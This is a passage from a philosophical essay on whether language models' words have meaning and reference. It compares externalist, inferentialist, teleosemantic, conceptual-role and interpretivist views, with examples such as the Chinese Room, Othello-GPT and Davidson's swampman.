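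Philosophers call this approach externalism. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply it to AI systems in general, using the example of a program that gives a woman a credit score of 550. Developers could have trained the same network to assess her taste in films, so Cappelen and Dever ask what makes this number an assessment of her credit. They look for the answer in the program's causal history. On one version of their proposal, a system can denote the main causal source of the information it received in training.

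Common names cause trouble for that version. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if the main source for "Muhammad" is a famous boxer, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. An inferentialist can avoid this result by looking at the conversation. The customer typed his own name and the model's reply takes it over from him, so if the score is wrong, it is wrong about him. Brandom explains the borrowing of names in general as a chain in which each speaker takes over a word from an earlier speaker.

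Saul Kripke, whose work inspired externalism, thought that borrowing a name also requires an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark has not borrowed it, because she doesn't intend to use it as others did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models can't borrow names. Millière and Buckner report two replies. Steffen Koch thinks that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue the patterns in its training text. Jessica Pepp thinks that repeating a name can be enough to pass on its reference.

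If repeating a name is enough to borrow it, borrowing shows very little about the borrower. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is about pesticides, but the photocopier understands nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think models' outputs inherit their meaning in a somewhat similar way. They also raise a difficulty for their own view. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up names for its parts, and it can't have inherited what those names refer to.

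Lucy also differs from the photocopier because she can respond when her teacher corrects her, either by sending him to the website or by withdrawing what she said. For an inferentialist, when she picked up the name she also took on responsibility for how she uses it. A model's words might therefore refer to Peano even if the model understood nothing about him.

### Must someone be conscious of the meaning?

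John Searle would say that a computer can't get understanding by borrowing it or by running any program. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, a man follows a program by hand, matching Chinese characters by their shapes. He passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of the characters. Haugeland was among those who objected that the whole system might understand. Searle replied that the man could memorise the instructions and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle later argued that a state counts as a thought only if it is the kind of state that could be conscious. On his view, a language model's outputs have only the meaning that people give them.

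Brandom gives consciousness no such role, so an inferentialist needs another explanation of why the man who memorised the instructions seems not to understand. Suppose a neighbour tells him in Chinese that the building is on fire. He replies fluently, urging everyone to leave, but stays in his chair. When a friend asks him in English whether there is a fire, he says no. What he says in Chinese has no effect on what he does or on what he says in English, and he can't notice that his two replies conflict. By Brandom's standard this is a serious failure of understanding, regardless of what the man is conscious of.

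Searle also considered putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. He thought this would change nothing, because the man inside would only receive more symbols. Inferentialists disagree. If the robot leaves the building when someone warns it in Chinese, and can explain why it left, they have grounds for saying that the robot understands, even though the man inside doesn't. Many people will feel that something is still missing, but we can't determine from this example whether it is meaning or only experience.

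### Could there be norms without a society?

On a simple causal theory, a state in a frog's brain represents flies if flies reliably cause it. The usual objection, as Millière and Buckner explain, is that if bees sometimes cause the state too, then it represents flies or bees, and the frog is never wrong. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, who developed the best-known theories of this kind, answered by appealing to function. A heart is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Similarly, for Millikan, the frog's state is supposed to occur when there is food in front of the frog, because that is when the state helped earlier frogs. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made a mistake, even though no other frog will correct it.

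Teleosemantics is a serious challenge to Brandom because it offers a standard of right and wrong that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. It also offers an answer to the gerrymandering problem. The flies that earlier frogs caught were also small dark moving things, so the frogs' past behaviour fits both "catching flies" and "catching small dark moving things". But only the fact that flies are food explains why catching them helped the frogs.

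An inferentialist can accept that the frog makes mistakes but point out that it cannot treat them as mistakes. It may snap at one pellet after another without taking anything as evidence against there being food there. The frog's response is therefore like a parrot's report, except that its function sets a standard for when it is correct, and this is still not enough for a concept. But an inferentialist who replies this way concedes that some norms can exist without a society, so Brandom has to explain why the norms of reasoning cannot.

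Language models have no evolutionary history, but training, like evolution, keeps some internal states and discards others according to how well they work. Next-token prediction doesn't look like the right kind of selection for representing the world. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that post-training can provide the right kind, because it favours states that help produce accurate answers. On this view, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, and having them wouldn't guarantee that it did.

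Some evidence suggests that a network can form a usable representation of something that does not appear in its training data. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could work out from its internal states which pieces were on which squares. When they altered those states as if a piece had been flipped, the network predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. Later work suggests that the network relies on many separate rules of thumb, some of them conflicting, rather than on one consistent model of the board.

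The theory has an odd consequence for models trained on human ratings. If raters reward popular errors about diet, the internal states behind those answers seem to have the function of tracking the raters' opinions, so repeating such an error would not be a malfunction. An automatic check on answers about prime numbers would instead select for correct answers. The same model might therefore represent facts about primes but only raters' opinions about diet.

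It also follows that a model with the same weights, produced by a random process, would represent nothing. Donald Davidson described a human version of this case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of him. Millikan accepts that the copy would have no thoughts. An inferentialist has some reason to credit it with thoughts, because from its first sentence people could ask it for reasons and hold it to what it said.

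### Could there be meaning without norms?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, try to explain meaning without norms. They are replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to imitate two people's messages by eavesdropping on them. The octopus might use the word "coconut" perfectly, but it couldn't pick out a coconut, and Bender and Koller think a model trained on text is in the same position.

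Piantadosi and Hill answer that picking things out is only one part of meaning, and that some words have meaning without it. A postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see or purely electronic. Nobody has thought of all the possible stamps, so people must know the word by the role stamps play. People pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A model that connects "stamp" with payment, letters and delivery has learned part of that role. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to recover the concepts from the text, much as a scientist can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon.

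Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have all of human meaning. On their view, the octopus could mean something by "coconut" without knowing what coconuts look like, just as people meant something by "water" before they knew it was H₂O. They add that nobody can tell from a model's training or architecture which meanings it has, because its meanings depend on how its internal states are related.

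The normative inferentialist's objection to conceptual-role semantics applies here too, as Piantadosi and Hill's own example of a stamp shows. A stamp entitles a letter to delivery, and someone who expected stamped letters to arrive but saw nothing wrong when the post office threw one away would not fully understand what a stamp is. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that people also write complaints about lost letters, so a model can learn that the post office was at fault. That seems right, but a model can learn which rules apply to the post office without being subject to any rules itself.

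Norms play a different role in Daniel Dennett's theory. He pointed out that a person playing against a chess computer could try to predict its moves from its physics or design, but would do much better by assuming that it wants to win and asking what it ought to do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs if this method predicts its behavior well and reliably, and that human beliefs are no different in kind. On this view, language models have beliefs to the extent that the method works for them, and it works less well when their answers change with the wording of a question.

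Dennett's interpreter, like Brandom's scorekeeper, therefore needs an idea of what a rational system ought to believe, but she uses it to make predictions. Brandom objects that the interpreter must already have beliefs of her own to interpret anything. Dennett can reply that she and other people interpret each other. His account then begins to resemble Brandom's community of scorekeepers, except that its members have no obligation to give each other reasons.

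### Can we simply observe that a machine understands?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that philosophers should begin with what anyone can observe, which is that ChatGPT answers questions. Their defence of this starting point goes roughly as follows:

1. People are excellent at detecting when something is speaking, believing or acting intentionally.
2. Many people who deal with language models judge that the models do these things.
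3. So there is a great deal of strong evidence that they do.
4. So people should believe it unless they find evidence against it.

They then argue that these abilities come together. Something that answers questions probably understands them, knows the answers and has the goal of giving them, so one observation supports several connected conclusions. They deny that this makes them functionalists, because they treat behaviour as evidence of a mind and not as what a mind consists in. The Chinese Room therefore doesn't worry them. By analogy, if Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the bare possibility that he is innocent is no reason to doubt his guilt.

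Critics usually argue that models lack something a mind needs, such as a body, feelings or the concept of truth. Cappelen and Dever reply either that a mind doesn't need it or that models have it. For instance, if a critic says that nobody can make assertions without the concept of truth, Cappelen and Dever can answer that ChatGPT makes assertions, so it must have the concept. The critic can argue in the opposite direction, that ChatGPT lacks the concept and so doesn't make assertions. Which argument is better depends on which premise has more evidence. Cappelen and Dever also reply more directly that training can give a system the aim of being truthful, as evolution gave hearts the aim of pumping blood.

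Inferentialists should welcome some of this. Cappelen and Dever accept ordinary judgements about ChatGPT by default, as Tom accepted Mina's claim, and ask critics for specific reasons against them. But people built their good record of detecting minds mostly with humans and animals, which nobody had trained to reproduce human writing. That record may not carry over to ChatGPT, just as a shopkeeper who recognises banknotes by the feel of the paper may never make a mistake until forgers buy the same paper.

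The method also gives an unclear answer about accountability. Suppose only someone who is answerable for a claim can assert it. Cappelen and Dever could observe that ChatGPT asserts things and conclude that it is answerable for them, while Sparrow and Flenady could conclude that it asserts nothing because they observe that nobody expects remorse from it. Both arguments draw on things people really do, so the disagreement is about whether asserting requires being answerable, and observing ChatGPT more closely won't settle that.

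### What divides the theories?

The theories disagree about people as well as machines. Brandom and Millikan think meaning needs norms, while Piantadosi and Hill explain the meaning of "stamp" without them. But Brandom and Millikan disagree about whether norms need a society, so they would reach different verdicts on the castaway who corrected her own marks. Mandelkern and Linzen think Lucy can borrow the name "Peano" just by picking it up from her community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she must intend to defer, and an inferentialist expects her to answer for what she says with the name.

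Philosophers who agree about current models can therefore disagree about future ones. Searle and the inferentialist Sambrotta both deny that current models understand language. If engineers built a robot that defended its claims, withdrew them when it should and kept its word, Searle would still deny that it understood language, but Sambrotta might have to accept that it did.

Leighton thinks we don't have to settle these disputes before saying whether language models take part in language. In his view, the rival theories all agree that speakers use language to coordinate, draw inferences from what others say, and correct mistakes. Each theory then adds a condition, such as an intention, a causal link or a biological function. Leighton recommends adding one only when it helps with a particular purpose. So he asks in what sense, and for what purposes, models speak, rather than whether they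 really do.

Leighton draws here on Huw Price, who distinguishes two kinds of representation. A fuel gauge represents by tracking the level in the tank, whereas a claim represents through its place in reasoning. Leighton thinks models' outputs clearly represent in the second way, and that whether they are also about the world depends on the framework. He adds that models are sensitive to norms, because they adjust when corrected, but are not responsible to those norms, because they don't recognise any commitment as their own.

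This helps with some practical questions. Someone who wants a letter translated needs a system that is sensitive to the norms of two languages, but may not care whether the system is responsible to those norms. The customer on warfarin needs someone to be responsible for the advice. People who argue about whether a chatbot "really" speaks may have different needs in mind.

But the common core is less widely shared than Leighton suggests. He says that everyone accepts the inferential role of a sentence like "The cat is on the mat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs express anything that could stand in inferential relations, so for them the core already assumes what is in dispute. Leighton also says that responsibility requires self-awareness and differs in kind from sensitivity to norms, and that this is a conceptual matter, not an engineering problem. That looks like the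 sort of further condition he asks others to justify by its usefulness. On the question of who is responsible, he has replaced the dispute over the word "speak" with the same dispute over the word "responsible".

The theories of meaning have different implications for cases that people can judge without thinking about machines, such as whether Davidson's copy has thoughts and whether a castaway can correct herself. Anyone who adopts a theory because she likes what it implies about chatbots also has to accept what it implies about the copy and the castaway. Choosing between these theories is therefore more than a choice of framework, unlike the dispute over Pluto. When astronomers voted in 2006 that Pluto was not a planet, they already agreed about its size and orbit, and either definition would have fitted the facts.
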